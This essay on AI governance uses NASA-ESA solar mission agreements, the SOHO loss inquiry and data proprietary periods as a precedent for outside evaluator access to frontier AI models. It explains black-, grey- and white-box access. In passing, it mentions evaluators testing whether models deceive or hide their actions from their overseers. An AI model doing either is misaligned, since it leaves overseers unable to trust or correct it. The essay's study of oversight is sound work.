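# Data-sharing terms in joint NASA-ESA solar missions as a precedent for outside audits of frontier AI models

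## The solar missions, the AI models and the question

NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) have studied the Sun together for decades, using spacecraft that carry instruments from American and European universities and laboratories. Written agreements specify who builds each part, who may use the measurements first and when everyone else gets them. Scientists who built an instrument for Solar Orbiter, the newest of these missions, must release its data publicly within three months.

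AI companies work under no such deadline. A company that trains a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, largely decides what an outside evaluator may see of it and for how long. The evaluator wants to know whether the model could, for example, help somebody carry out a cyberattack or deceive the people who run it. Finding out often requires looking inside the model as well as sending it questions. Could terms like those of the solar missions give evaluators that access? Where does the comparison fail because a stolen AI model is far more dangerous than stolen solar data? Nobody seems to have published this comparison, so the two sets of terms have to come from separate literatures.

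### Three spacecraft

Ulysses is the oldest of the three missions and the only one that has ended. It began as the International Solar Polar Mission, and the National Research Council's *U.S.-European Collaboration in Space Science* (1998) lists it under that name, with the later one in brackets. Each agency was originally going to supply a spacecraft, but NASA cancelled its own in 1981 and only ESA's flew. NASA supplied the nuclear power source, the tracking and the launch, aboard the space shuttle Discovery on 6 October 1990. A joint team ran the mission from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. Ulysses measured magnetic fields, energetic particles and the solar wind (the stream of charged particles flowing from the Sun), but had no camera. Its path took it over both of the Sun's poles, where no spacecraft had been before. The agencies ended the mission on 30 June 2009.

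SOHO, the Solar and Heliospheric Observatory, has been in space for 31 years, though ESA planned a two-year mission. It has an uninterrupted view of the Sun from a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth in the Sun's direction. Its instruments cover everything from sound waves in the solar interior to the corona (the Sun's outer atmosphere) and the solar wind. According to ESA's *Mission Team*, companies in 14 European countries, led by Matra Marconi Space, built it for ESA. NASA launched it on 2 December 1995 and controls it from the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland. NASA's *About the SOHO Mission* lists twelve instruments, nine under European leaders and three under American ones, with more than 200 other scientists in supporting roles.

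The SOHO mission nearly ended in 1998, when controllers lost contact with the spacecraft. A rescue team took three months to find and recover it, according to ESA's *Sun-watcher SOHO celebrates thirty years* (2025). In June 2026, ESA's member states approved extensions for 13 missions, including SOHO and Solar Orbiter, according to Agence Europe's *ESA extends 13 scientific missions* (2026). That December, on the anniversary of SOHO's launch, Weitering and Malik (2026) described the mission as ongoing in *On this day in space! Dec. 2, 1995*.

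Solar Orbiter goes much closer to the Sun, to 0.28 of the distance between the Earth and the Sun, inside Mercury's orbit. Airbus built the spacecraft for ESA, which leads the mission and controls it from Darmstadt in Germany, and NASA paid for the Atlas V rocket that launched it on 10 February 2020. Six of its ten instruments observe the Sun from a distance, and the other four measure the particles and fields that reach the spacecraft (Müller, St. Cyr and colleagues, 2020, *The Solar Orbiter mission*). Repeated passes by Venus tilt the orbit, so the instruments see more and more of the Sun's poles. The original mission runs until one of those passes, on 24 December 2026. On the schedule Müller and colleagues give, the orbit reaches 24 degrees of solar latitude in January 2027 and 33 degrees in July 2029, so the best polar views fall in the extension. Recent results in UK Solar Physics' *Solar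 Orbiter science nuggets (November 2026 releases)* (2026) include a study that used one of the American instruments to follow a shock wave from a solar eruption on its way to Mars.

### Who promises what to whom

Each instrument has a principal investigator (PI), the scientist who leads the team that builds it and who is responsible for its operation and data. The PI, the co-investigators and their engineers make up the instrument team. Most work for universities and research institutes, and their funding often comes from a national space agency rather than from ESA or NASA. National agencies of ESA's member states provided eight of Solar Orbiter's ten instruments.

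ESA and NASA provide the spacecraft, the rocket and years of operations, which no institute could afford, and this gives them bargaining power. ESA invited proposals for Solar Orbiter's instruments in September 2007, NASA followed a month later, and the selection became official in March 2009. A team competing for a place on board has good reason to accept the attached conditions, including those about data, and accepts them long before there are any data to argue over.

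NASA and ESA set the terms of a joint mission in a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written agreement that divides the work, rights and costs. The clearest example is the MOU for the Hubble Space Telescope, which is not a solar mission. According to the National Research Council, ESA promised in this MOU, dated 7 October 1977, to provide the telescope's solar panels, one of its main scientific instruments and 15 staff positions at the institute that runs it. In exchange, European astronomers would get at least 15 percent of the observing time. By 1998 they were getting about 20 percent, because their proposals did well in open competition.

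A signed MOU does not guarantee that each agency will contribute what it planned. NASA and ESA signed one for the International Solar Polar Mission in 1979, and NASA cancelled its spacecraft two years later. The agencies' contributions also changed during the planning of Solar Orbiter. NASA had picked two instruments and two further sensors for study, then announced in March 2011 that it would pay for only one instrument and one sensor, plus the rocket. ESA's science committee decided to make the missing measurements with European-led instruments. Checking whether a term in such an agreement held therefore requires looking at what the parties did afterwards.

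### What there is to see inside a model

A typical frontier model turns text into long lists of numbers, puts those numbers through many layers of arithmetic and turns the result back into text. In one very small piece of that arithmetic, the model might take the numbers 2 and 3, multiply the first by 0.5 and the second by −1, and add the products to get −2. The multipliers are called weights. The result is called an activation, and later layers use it in their own calculations. If the next two numbers are 4 and 1, the weights are still 0.5 and −1, but the activation is now 1.

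Real models have many billions of weights, and nobody chooses them by hand. During training, a program adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous number of examples, until the model's output improves. It bases each adjustment on gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would change the result. Because the weights are set this way, the developer (the company that trains and owns the model) can have every weight on file and still not know how the model arrives at a given answer.

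Giving an outsider a model's weights is quite different from giving them its activations. Anyone who copies the weights has the model itself and can run it on their own computers, train it further and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Some companies publish their weights anyway. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for independent audits of AI companies, deals mainly with companies that do not, because outsiders need permission only when the weights are closed. Activations are produced while the model processes a particular input, so a recording of them covers only that run. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often keep some or all of that text from ordinary users. A model's internals are its weights, activations, gradients and unpublished reasoning text.

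Evaluators describe what they get in terms of boxes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give the definitions:

- **Black-box access:** the evaluator can send the model questions or tasks and examine what comes back. Sometimes the reasoning text comes with it.
- **Grey-box access:** the evaluator also gets a limited view of the internals, for example some of the activations, or the probability the model gave to each possible next word.
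- **White-box access:** the evaluator has full access to the system, can read activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Fine-tuning can help to establish whether a model that refuses a dangerous task would be able to do it.

An evaluator can do much of this without a copy of the weights. Under an arrangement known as structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own machines and lets the evaluator use some grey-box and white-box tools through a software interface. By contrast, once solar data are in a public archive, anyone can download and keep them, and the team that produced them no longer has a say in how they are used.

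Besides access to the model itself, Charnock and colleagues count time and information about the model as part of access. The information includes how the developer trained the model and what the developer's own tests found. They give time considerable weight. An evaluator has to design a test, run it, find the mistakes and run it again, so even the deepest access is of little use if it lasts only a few days.

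### The people who look from outside

An outside evaluator, or auditor, is a person or body that tests or audits a developer's AI models and is independent of that developer. Four are mentioned often. METR, a non-profit organisation in California, is best known for measuring how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research, which started in London, tests models for deception, such as hiding their actions from the people in charge of them. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the Department of Commerce.

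Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the two government institutes before release found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. But outside testers can have little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Most outside assessments do not get even that far, Brundage and colleagues write, and rely on public information and products that anyone can use. A developer that grants more access usually does so through a one-off contract that the public rarely sees, and the developer can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of them work at METR or Apollo Research, which would benefit from wider access. But they are also among the people best placed to know what such contracts contain, so their description deserves more trust than the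 usual complaint from an interested party.

### What a precedent would have to show

A data-sharing clause from a solar MOU is worth adapting into a rule for AI companies only if it worked in the solar missions. That means instrument teams released their data when the terms required it, outsiders made good use of the data, and good teams kept offering to build instruments. ESA calls SOHO a "role model for open data policies", but it was praising its own mission on an anniversary. It also matters whom the terms worked for. When the National Research Council chose its cases, it knew that people regarded some joint missions as a success for one partner and a failure for the other.

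It is harder to establish why the terms worked. Instrument teams may share their data because the agencies control the only way to get instruments into space. Or they may want only a short head start, since it lets them publish the first papers and they lose little when others join in afterwards. Sharing may also come easily because nobody can do any harm with an ultraviolet image of the corona. All of these explanations may be partly true, and they have very different consequences for AI.

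If the solar missions shared their data because of the agencies' bargaining power, someone would need similar power over AI developers, perhaps a government or a very large customer. If they shared it because of the head start, developers might accept a period of confidentiality followed by publication, although a competitor could still profit from details of a model's design long after three months. If they shared it mainly because the data was harmless, the precedent doesn't support releasing model weights, though it might support releasing other things, such as an evaluator's results.

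The difference between data and instruments also complicates the comparison. A solar team releases its instrument's measurements but keeps the instrument, whereas an evaluator with white-box access to an AI model examines something closer to the instrument itself. Recorded activations resemble solar data because they are readings from one occasion, while the weights are more like the hardware that produced them. The rules on who may inspect an instrument could therefore matter as much for AI audits as the better-known rules on who gets the data.

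## Who owns the instruments and who may inspect them

Owning an instrument on a spacecraft can mean having legal title to the hardware, deciding what it does and sending its commands, being responsible for whether it works, or having rights in its data. On a joint mission, the partners usually divide these rights and responsibilities. When controllers lost contact with SOHO in 1998, ESA owned the spacecraft, employees of an American company were sending its commands under a contract with NASA, and twelve principal investigators were responsible for the instruments on board.

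The developer of a frontier model normally owns the weights, runs the model, answers for its behavior and decides who sees its internals. An outside evaluator asks the developer to share a small part of this control and responsibility, which developers have had little practice doing. NASA, ESA and the institutes that build instruments have shared them since the 1970s, and they routinely inspect hardware they do not own.

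### The Ulysses agreement of 1979

The National Research Council reprinted the whole MOU for the mission that became Ulysses. NASA and ESA signed it on 29 March 1979, when they still planned to launch two spacecraft on one space shuttle in early 1983 and send them over opposite poles of the Sun. None of its 20 articles covers legal ownership. The text refers only to "the NASA spacecraft" and "the ESA spacecraft". Each agency was paying the full cost of its own share (Article 12), so they had little to dispute.

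Articles 4 and 5 required NASA and ESA to build one spacecraft each. NASA was also to supply the American instruments for both spacecraft, launch both and provide the nuclear power source for ESA's. It was to receive the data through its Deep Space Network of large radio antennas and provide a control centre. ESA was to supply its own instruments, deliver everything to the United States and send staff to NASA's control centre.

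ESA would therefore depend on NASA's antennas and building to operate its own spacecraft. NASA might easily have ended up in charge of it, but the last sentence of Article 5 made ESA responsible for all decisions about operating its spacecraft in orbit. In 1998 twelve ESA employees were still running Ulysses from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. An evaluator who works on a developer's computers is in a similar position, and would want the agreement to state who decides which tests to run.

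The agencies also mixed the instruments so that each spacecraft would carry both American and European ones. Article 3 allowed changes to the selection only if the heads of science at both agencies agreed. A separate article on data rights gave each PI a year's head start on publication.

Article 7 covers inspection. Each agency was to review its own spacecraft before launch, with representatives of the other agency taking part. The two project managers would describe these reviews beforehand in a shared technical document, so neither side could add requirements late in the process. After engineers had attached the two spacecraft to each other, a joint panel with one chair from each agency would review them. NASA and ESA would decide together whether the spacecraft were ready to launch, so either agency could delay the other.

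NASA had a further right of inspection, limited to safety, because the spacecraft would travel in a crewed shuttle. Article 8 made its project manager responsible for checking that both spacecraft and all their instruments met the shuttle's safety requirements. The project managers had to give each other whatever documents this required.

Both agencies had good reason to accept inspection, because a fault in one spacecraft could have destroyed the other as well. Under Article 16, neither agency could claim compensation from the other for damage to its property during shuttle operations, even if the other had been negligent, so each had a strong incentive to check the other's spacecraft beforehand.

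The agreement offered much less protection against a partner that stopped doing its share. NASA and ESA promised only their "best efforts", and Article 13 made all their commitments subject to their own funding procedures. Disagreements went from the project managers to more senior officials and finally to the heads of the two agencies. If the heads could not settle a dispute, they could take it to arbitration only by mutual agreement.

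### NASA cancels its spacecraft

The solar polar mission had funding problems even before NASA and ESA signed their agreement. According to the National Research Council, Congress approved the mission in 1978 but effectively cut $5 million from the first request of $13 million to help pay for cost overruns on the shuttle. The Carter administration later delayed the launch from 1983 to 1985. Then the Reagan administration cut $107 million from the 1982 budget of NASA's space science office, and NASA absorbed a good part of that by dropping the $43 million it had planned to spend on the mission.

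ESA tried to save the second spacecraft by proposing that NASA buy a West German one. NASA found the idea scientifically acceptable and asked the White House budget office how to proceed, since it would need extra money from 1983 to 1986. The budget director, David Stockman, refused the extra money in a letter dated 22 June 1981, which the National Research Council also reprinted. But he said NASA could move funds within its existing budget, particularly for projects that involved "important international commitments".

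On 4 September 1981, NASA's new administrator, James Beggs, told ESA that he would not request funds for the American spacecraft. He had not consulted ESA first. The independent study of the options that Congress had requested arrived five days later.

The cancelled spacecraft would have carried European as well as American instruments. More than 200 scientists at 65 universities and institutes had joined the mission, and companies on both sides of the Atlantic had made large financial commitments. The two agencies had agreed on a payload that neither was supposed to change alone, but that agreement did not help the teams that lost their spacecraft.

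ESA would have had a hard time enforcing the MOU. NASA could point to Article 13, although Stockman's letter suggests that NASA's priorities, as well as its funding, were part of the problem. The text gave ESA no claim to compensation, and the dispute procedure led to a meeting with the man who had made the decision. The National Research Council criticised the MOU because it warned that NASA might cancel but did not state clearly that the mission depended on a vote in Congress every year. Many Europeans did not understand this until too late.

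NASA kept its other promises, and Ulysses flew with the mix of instruments that the agencies had chosen in 1978. NASA doesn't seem to have saved much money. According to GAO's *Space Exploration* (1988), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, NASA's estimated share was about $215 million under the original plan and $207.2 million by 1988, and launch delays had increased costs.

The cancellation significantly reduced international partners' confidence in NASA, according to the University of Arizona's *Ulysses* page. European scientists first studied SOHO as a purely European mission, partly because of the tension that followed. Johnson-Freese (1987), in *Canceling the United States Solar-Polar Spacecraft*, concluded that Europe had since gained a stronger bargaining position and moved towards being able to work in space on its own. Loss of trust is a slow form of enforcement, and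 it works only between partners who expect to need each other again.

The terms of the next agreement were stated more candidly, though they were no more binding. In March 1995 ESA asked to extend the Ulysses MOU by six years and three months, the time the spacecraft took to orbit the Sun. A year later NASA offered up to six one-year renewals, in letters that the National Research Council collected. Either side would "endeavor" to give six months' notice before ending the agreement. ESA accepted, this time knowing what it would get.

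An AI developer that volunteers access to an evaluator is in much the same position as NASA in 1981. The developer can withdraw access if its priorities change, and an agreement like the Ulysses MOU would give the evaluator little recourse. The evaluator is worse off than ESA in one respect, because ESA still had its own spacecraft.

### American instruments on European spacecraft

On the two later missions, the agencies avoided this risk by using a single ESA-provided spacecraft for each. European national bodies paid for SOHO's nine European-led instruments, and NASA paid for the three American-led ones. The instrument teams came from 39 institutes in 15 countries. NASA also launched and operated SOHO and supplied some of the spacecraft's equipment, including tape recorders and Sun sensors. According to the National Research Council, the two agencies' shares of the cost were nearly equal.

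Under the SOHO MOU, "ESA retains ownership of the spacecraft" and is responsible for the safety and technical integrity of the spacecraft and its instruments "at all times". NASA, however, had day-to-day command.

ESA also commands Solar Orbiter. NASA provided the rocket, a wide-angle camera called the Solar Orbiter Heliospheric Imager, and one sensor that measures particles in the solar wind. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center manages the American contributions, according to *ESA To Collaborate with NASA on Solar Science Mission* (2011). The agencies signed the mission's MOU in Paris and Washington on 23 February and 6 March 2012, and the U.S. Department of State published it in the US treaty series as *Space cooperation* (2012).

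### What instrument teams have to show ESA

ESA's *Solar Orbiter Science Management Plan* (2007) sets out the duties of the people who built Solar Orbiter's instruments. ESA used the plan as a reference document when it invited proposals.

Before the instruments were chosen, a committee of independent experts assessed the science in every proposal, while ESA's staff examined the engineering, management and costs. Nobody who hoped to become a PI could sit on the committee or take part in the selection. A scientist with a smaller role in a proposal could join the committee if strictly necessary, but could not vote on that proposal or its competitors. Each team also needed a letter from its national funding agency, and ESA would not start building until its member states had approved the teams' funding commitments. This was a sensible precaution after 1981, but it did not stop NASA from reducing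 its contribution in 2011.

The PI's duties fill almost two pages. The PI must:

- deliver test models of the instrument, so that the company building the spacecraft can check the connections before the real one arrives;
- deliver the flight instrument itself, spare parts and the equipment for testing it on the ground;
- calibrate the instrument before and after launch, and write a manual that outside scientists can use;
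- maintain the instrument's software until the mission ends, then hand it over for the archive.

ESA's project office monitors the design, development and testing of every instrument. In regular reports and formal reviews, the instrument's team has to "demonstrate to ESA" that the instrument serves the mission's scientific goals, fits the spacecraft and is on schedule. The standard is an interface document that ESA and the team have agreed on. ESA's science operations staff also follow the instruments' development and take part in tests. After launch, ESA's control centre checks a set of readings from the instruments and alerts the team if any are outside their normal limits.

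These strong inspection rights rest on ESA's bargaining power and on a written agreement, made years earlier, about what counts as passing. AI evaluators mostly lack both. However, ESA's reviews are closer to a careful customer's checks than to an independent audit. ESA is part of the mission and wants it to fly on time, and the reviews are designed to establish whether an instrument will work without harming other instruments nearby.

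### The inquiry into the loss of SOHO

The closest these missions came to an audit was a joint investigation in 1998. Controllers lost contact with SOHO in the early hours of 25 June, and the science directors of ESA and NASA appointed a joint board to find out why. The board's final report is Trella, Greenfield and colleagues (1998), *SOHO Mission Interruption Joint NASA/ESA Investigation Board Final Report*.

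Massimo Trella, ESA's inspector general, and Michael Greenfield, a senior NASA safety official, co-chaired the board. Ten people signed the report, four from ESA and six from NASA. ESA had announced that members would also come from the scientific community, but outsiders took part only as consultants. The consultants included a scientist from University College London, a human factors specialist from Georgia Tech and an employee of Matra Marconi Space, which had built SOHO.

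The board could impound equipment and records, hold hearings, order tests and take statements from witnesses, and everyone at both agencies had to cooperate and hand over any records it wanted. It was told to find causes and improve procedures without placing blame. It interviewed nine people: three from NASA, one from ESA, one from Matra and four from AlliedSignal Technical Services Corporation, the contractor that operated SOHO for NASA. It also reviewed the spacecraft's telemetry, the agreements between the agencies and the history of the computer commands. One of the documents was an internal change request that the contractor did not normally send to NASA, ESA or Matra.

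Nothing on the spacecraft had broken. SOHO has three gyroscopes that measure how fast it is rolling, and Trella and colleagues traced the loss to mistakes in handling them:

1. After a routine calibration, the operators' commands switched off gyroscope A to prolong its life. SOHO's emergency mode depended on A. The software should have restarted it automatically in an emergency, but somebody had left out the command that enabled this.
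2. Another faulty command left gyroscope B too sensitive, so that it showed 20 times the true rate of roll. SOHO went into emergency mode. The operators corrected B and did not notice that A was off.
3. As they began the recovery, SOHO's control system relied on the stopped gyroscope and fired thrusters to correct a roll error that did not exist. This set the spacecraft rolling. B detected the roll, correctly this time, and triggered the emergency mode again.
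4. The operators saw that A showed no roll and B showed some. They decided that B was faulty and turned it off.
5. SOHO rolled faster, tilted away from the Sun and fell silent.

The emergency lasted more than five hours. If anyone had checked during that time whether gyroscope A was spinning, SOHO would have been safe.

The board then asked why nobody had checked. It found that the contractor had changed tested command sequences without proper review, partly to save money, and had abolished the post of lead engineer. The post of NASA operations director for the project had once been full-time. By 1998 it took up less than a tenth of one person's time and had changed hands five times, most recently three weeks before the loss. NASA's simulator had indicated problems with that week's plan, and engineers were still trying to explain the results while the operators carried out the plan.

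ESA was formally responsible but usually had only two people on site, an ESA technical manager and a Matra engineer. Neither knew the computer language in which the operators wrote their commands, so they could not read what they needed to check, and ESA's right to look after its spacecraft did little good. Evaluators of AI models could easily have the same problem if they win access but lack the staff or tools to use it.

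The faulty command sequence, A_CONFIG_N, originally only set up the gyroscopes again after calibration. The contractor added an option to switch one off but kept the old name and told neither ESA nor Matra. Anyone who reviewed the plan by reading the list of names would have seen nothing new. An evaluator can miss a change in the same way when a developer updates an AI model that the evaluator has already tested and keeps selling it under the same name.

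In the same year, the National Research Council praised the division of work on SOHO as "extremely clean". It was writing mainly about how the agencies developed the mission, and the division was clean as written. Trella and colleagues looked at what people were doing two years after launch and found that the arrangement left nobody clearly in charge in an emergency, a problem that reading the MOU would not have revealed.

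The board was not very independent by the standards of an outside audit. Four of its ten signatories worked at Goddard, the NASA centre responsible for operating SOHO. One of the consultants was SOHO's former mission operations director, who was also a witness. Matra, whose engineer had helped to decide that gyroscope B was faulty, carried out the detailed analysis of the failure. The board still criticised both agencies. Perhaps its full access to the records mattered more than who its members worked for. Or perhaps the agencies could be frank because they wanted their spacecraft back and had no competitor waiting to exploit the findings. An AI developer under investigation would have more to lose from being frank.

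The board told the agencies to review every procedure changed since launch, with ESA in the lead, and to finish before SOHO resumed routine operations. It also wanted them to reconsider how they divided responsibility and whether they had enough staff. The board's review came after the damage, but the National Research Council recommended that independent bodies review joint missions while they are still running.

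The agencies published the board's findings quickly. The final report came out on its deadline, 31 August 1998, 67 days after the loss, according to ESA's *Recovery of SOHO spacecraft continues successfully as Investigation Board releases final report* (1998). Specialists from both agencies took questions from the press on 3 September, and by the next day ESA (1998) had put the full text online. The report contains the names and job titles of the people interviewed, a timeline of the emergency down to the second and a history of the faulty commands.

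## How long instrument teams keep data to themselves

The teams that built SOHO's instruments had a head start of about a year with the data, so the public could wait longer for the measurements than for the findings on the spacecraft's loss. Space scientists call this an exclusive-use period or a proprietary period. It is defined by what the team alone may do with the data, for how long, and what event starts the period. Some terms keep outsiders from using the data at all, while others let them see it but give the team the right to publish first.

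The event that starts a period of exclusive use is easy to overlook, but it can change the end date by months. Suppose an instrument takes a reading on 1 January, the spacecraft sends it to Earth on 1 March, and the team gets a processed copy on 1 April. Three months of exclusive use would end on 1 April, 1 June or 1 July, depending on which event starts the period. Such delays are normal on Solar Orbiter, which is often far from Earth. Its science data take several weeks to months to arrive, according to ESA's *Access to Solar Orbiter Low Latency Data*.

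### From one year to three months

The Ulysses terms are in Article 10 of the 1979 memorandum of understanding. Wenzel's *Ulysses Agreements on Data Rights* reproduces them together with the scientists' own rules. ESA's *SOHO Science Operations Plan* (1995) contains a policy that the principal investigators had agreed to follow. The Solar Orbiter terms are in ESA's 2007 management plan.

| Mission | What the team alone may do | For how long | What starts the clock |
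|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses (1979) | Publish first | One year | The PI receives processed data and the necessary information about the spacecraft |
| SOHO (1995) | Analyse the data for publication, or choose partners to do so | One year, as a goal | The PI receives the data |
| Solar Orbiter (2007) | Calibrate and verify the data | Three months | The team receives the original telemetry and information on the spacecraft's orbit, orientation and status |

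Article 10 did not stop other people from seeing the data during the PI's year. In October 1979 the Ulysses scientists agreed on rules for a data file that the teams would share. They could study one another's measurements in this file but generally could not publish from it. Publishing any team's data required its PI's permission, and anyone planning a study that relied heavily on the shared data had to consult the PI first.

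After the year ended, the teams had to deposit cleaned-up records in American and European data centres, and interested scientists could then get them "upon reasonable request". Article 10 set no deadline for the deposit, so outsiders had no guarantee of getting the data when the exclusive period ended. The agencies' original call for instruments left even the length of that period for NASA, ESA and each investigator to agree on.

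SOHO's policy was more open in some ways. Every PI could look at every other team's data from the start to plan observations or judge whether a joint study was worthwhile, but could not analyse them for publication. Summary data, including images, were to be public immediately. The one-year wait applied to calibrated data, which the team has corrected for the instrument's quirks and ageing.

But the year was only a goal, and each team wrote its own detailed rules. It was also unclear when the year began, because either of two deliveries could count as receiving the data. PIs working at NASA's Goddard centre could receive live data in less than a minute, while a complete set came by post on CD-ROM up to 30 days after it had reached NASA.

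The SOHO PIs wrote their own rules, which may explain why the rules were soft. On Solar Orbiter, ESA set the three-month term before it had chosen any PIs. Every team had to state in its proposal what resources it would set aside to archive its data on time, and its funding agencies had to agree. The term applies to data taken after commissioning, the first checks in orbit.

### A reward becomes time for checking

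In 1995 ESA openly treated the head start as a reward. It described SOHO's policy as a balance. Free access would bring in skills the teams lacked, but the teams had put in so much personal effort that they deserved some protection, and rewarding them would motivate them to keep working for everyone's benefit. Each PI had to announce a publication policy and declare the number of early papers. These papers could also credit engineers and technicians, who might otherwise get no recognition.

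On 12 October 2007, ESA's Solar System Working Group, an advisory committee of scientists that reviews mission plans, supported "the removal of any proprietary period" for Solar Orbiter's data. It also recommended that principal investigators get adequate funding to make this possible. Under this proposal, the teams would lose their period of exclusive access, which was part of their compensation, and get money to process the data instead.

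ESA did not go quite that far. The December 2007 version of the plan still gives the teams "exclusive data rights", but only for calibration and verification. It doesn't explain how ESA would detect a team using the three months to write papers.

How long a team should keep its data private depends on the reason for the delay. Exclusive access given as a reward can last a fixed time and end on the agreed day, whether or not the team has made good use of it. If the team needs the time to check its data, the period should last only as long as that work requires, and it ought to shrink as teams automate their calibration. It can also grow, because a team that has not managed to calibrate its data has a legitimate reason to keep them. The team is usually the best judge of whether the data are ready, so its decision is hard to challenge.

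Hinode, a Japanese-led solar mission in which ESA and NASA take part, still had a conventional proprietary period when ESA was drafting these terms. The period ended on 27 May 2007. ESA's *Hinode Science Data Centre Europe* (2007) describes how a three-man group in Oslo had an archive ready by November 2006, two weeks after the first data files became available, but had to wait for the proprietary period to end before opening it to the public. Meanwhile, the group added preview images and better search tools. The archive held about 2 million data files when it opened.

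### The three-month rule in practice

ESA released the first Solar Orbiter data on 30 September 2020. The data came from three of the four instruments that measure the spacecraft's surroundings: a particle detector (EPD), a radio and plasma wave instrument (RPW) and a magnetometer (MAG). ESA's *Solar Orbiter releases first data to the public* (2020) includes the teams' account of what they had been doing before the release.

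The magnetometer team, at Imperial College London, had to identify the small magnetic fields the spacecraft produces when its circuits switch on and off. Other corrections were for temperature, because a detector's readings depend on how warm it is and the nearest thermometer is often some distance away. The EPD team cleaned and calibrated most of its first data by hand and hoped to automate much of this later.

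This left little time for discoveries. Tim Horbury, the magnetometer's principal investigator, said that nobody had yet looked in great detail at much of the data his team was releasing. At least for his team, the exclusive period seems to have been what ESA intended in 2007.

The fourth instrument, the Solar Wind Analyser (SWA), missed the first release. Its team had trouble operating the sensors' high voltages safely, so it had collected less data and had less time to understand how the sensors behaved. ESA expected to publish SWA's data later that year.

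Whether the other three instruments released their data on time depends on when the 90-day limit starts. Their science phase began on 15 June (UK Solar Physics, 2020), so their oldest science readings could be 107 days old at the release. ESA counts the 90 days from when the data reach Earth, and it considered the deadline met. Five weeks later, Bonnin (2020), in *Data Policy and Credits*, gave a stricter rule for RPW, under which data become public 90 days after the instrument takes them. By that rule, any RPW readings from the first days were about two weeks late. The rule also means the deadline can pass before the data reach Earth. The RPW team may also provide preliminary data to people who ask.

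Metis is a telescope that blocks out the Sun's bright disc to photograph the corona. Its team, like ESA, counts from the download of the telemetry, and anyone may use data from the main part of the mission three months later. Until then the team has the "privilege" of using the data, and it invites others to collaborate. This sounds more like the old head start than time reserved for calibration.

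Data that Metis took during the cruise phase, before its regular observations started, are available only on request. As of 2020, that phase was scheduled to last until November 2021 for all the instruments that observe the Sun from a distance. The Metis team considers its rules fully consistent with ESA's open data policy, although under ESA's 2007 terms the three-month periods start after commissioning, with no separate exception for the cruise phase.

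The largest departures from the three-month rule involve PHI, which maps magnetic fields on the Sun's surface. The Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research's *SO/PHI Data Releases* (2023) dates the first release to 3 December 2022. That release covered the first two observing periods of PHI's high-resolution telescope. The team's published timeline of observations begins in March and April 2022, so the data were probably at least seven months old when released. They were late unless they had taken four months to reach Earth.

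In the second release, in July 2023, the team published only part of the data from the next three observing periods and withheld all the data from the period after that. It released data that it had calibrated properly, or whose calibration it did not expect to improve soon. Some files needed to correct blurring in the images were missing, mostly because the telescope had not been pointing in the right direction to record them. The team also left out some maps of how fast gas on the Sun moves towards or away from the spacecraft, because flaws in the processing could distort them.

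The team is open about these gaps. The Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research says on its website that "not all observed data are released" and shows when the instrument was observing, so outsiders can find out what is missing and ask for it. They can often use unreleased data for limited purposes "under competent supervision". Supervision is a reasonable precaution with data that could mislead a newcomer, but it means an outsider may still need help and permission from the instrument's builders years after the three months have passed.

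### NASA's rule: no exclusive period, but up to six months

NASA has gone further than ESA, at least in principle. Its *Scientific Information Policy for the Science Mission Directorate* (2022) applies to all of the agency's science missions and rules out any period of exclusive access to their data. Teams may take time to calibrate and validate the data, but this period must be as short as possible and no longer than six months.

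NASA's *Heliophysics Division Science Data Management Policy* (2025) applies this to heliophysics, the study of the Sun and its influence on the space around it. The limit is again six months, but data normally reach NASA's archives within one month. The 14 February 2025 version was still current in June 2026, when NASA's *Heliophysics Digital Resource Library (HDRL) Program Review Report* (2026) cited it. By then, NASA's main archive for solar missions stored only data with no restrictions on use.

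The maximum delay under NASA's rule is therefore twice as long as ESA's three months for Solar Orbiter, even though ESA says it grants exclusive rights and NASA says it does not. For outsiders, the actual delay matters more than the label, and NASA's usual delay of one month is shorter than both limits.

NASA also uses its policy to influence partners. The policy recommends that NASA join new missions led by others only if the partner shares the data openly on the same terms, including the six-month limit on calibration. NASA has announced that it intends to make this a requirement, with 12 months' notice. *SMD Science Information Policy (SPD-41a)*, a set of NASA questions and answers updated in March 2026, states that the agency will discuss the exclusive periods on existing missions such as Hubble case by case and will not override international agreements already in force.

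A mission with exceptional reasons can ask for more than six months. NASA may also relax the policy because of technical difficulties, unreasonable costs or harm to students' work. For now it puts more effort into helping scientists comply than into punishing those who don't. Researchers may include the reasonable costs of complying in their budgets, and NASA accepts that it will be able to support fewer projects if total funding stays the same.

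### The case for a head start, and the case against

Building an instrument takes years that a scientist could have spent writing papers. Solar Orbiter's teams waited eleven years from their selection to the first science data. The builders get salaries, but academic careers depend heavily on publications, and a working detector doesn't count as one. If anybody can publish as soon as the data arrive, an ambitious scientist may prefer to let others build the instruments.

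Builders can also be rewarded in other ways. The Metis team recommends that outside users list members of its operations team as authors, while the PHI team appreciates this but doesn't require it. When ESA released the first Solar Orbiter data, a journal published a special issue describing the mission and its instruments, and the teams ask later users to cite such papers. NASA gives peer-reviewed data and software the same value as peer-reviewed articles when it reviews proposals. Most of these rewards depend on courtesy or a review panel's judgement, so they are less certain than a year of exclusive access to the data.

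Instrument teams also have advantages under any data policy, because they know the instrument better than anyone else, help plan its observations and see the results first. Solar Orbiter got all its instruments even though teams could keep data to themselves for only three months. This suggests that a full year isn't necessary, although ESA also offered a rare chance to fly close to the Sun, and nobody knows which teams stayed away.

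A second worry is that people in a hurry will publish errors. An outsider who used raw magnetometer readings might mistake the spacecraft's own magnetic field for a feature of the solar wind. During commissioning, the RPW team kept changing how it took measurements, which makes those data unsuitable for statistics. This danger justifies a delay, but only until somebody has made the main corrections.

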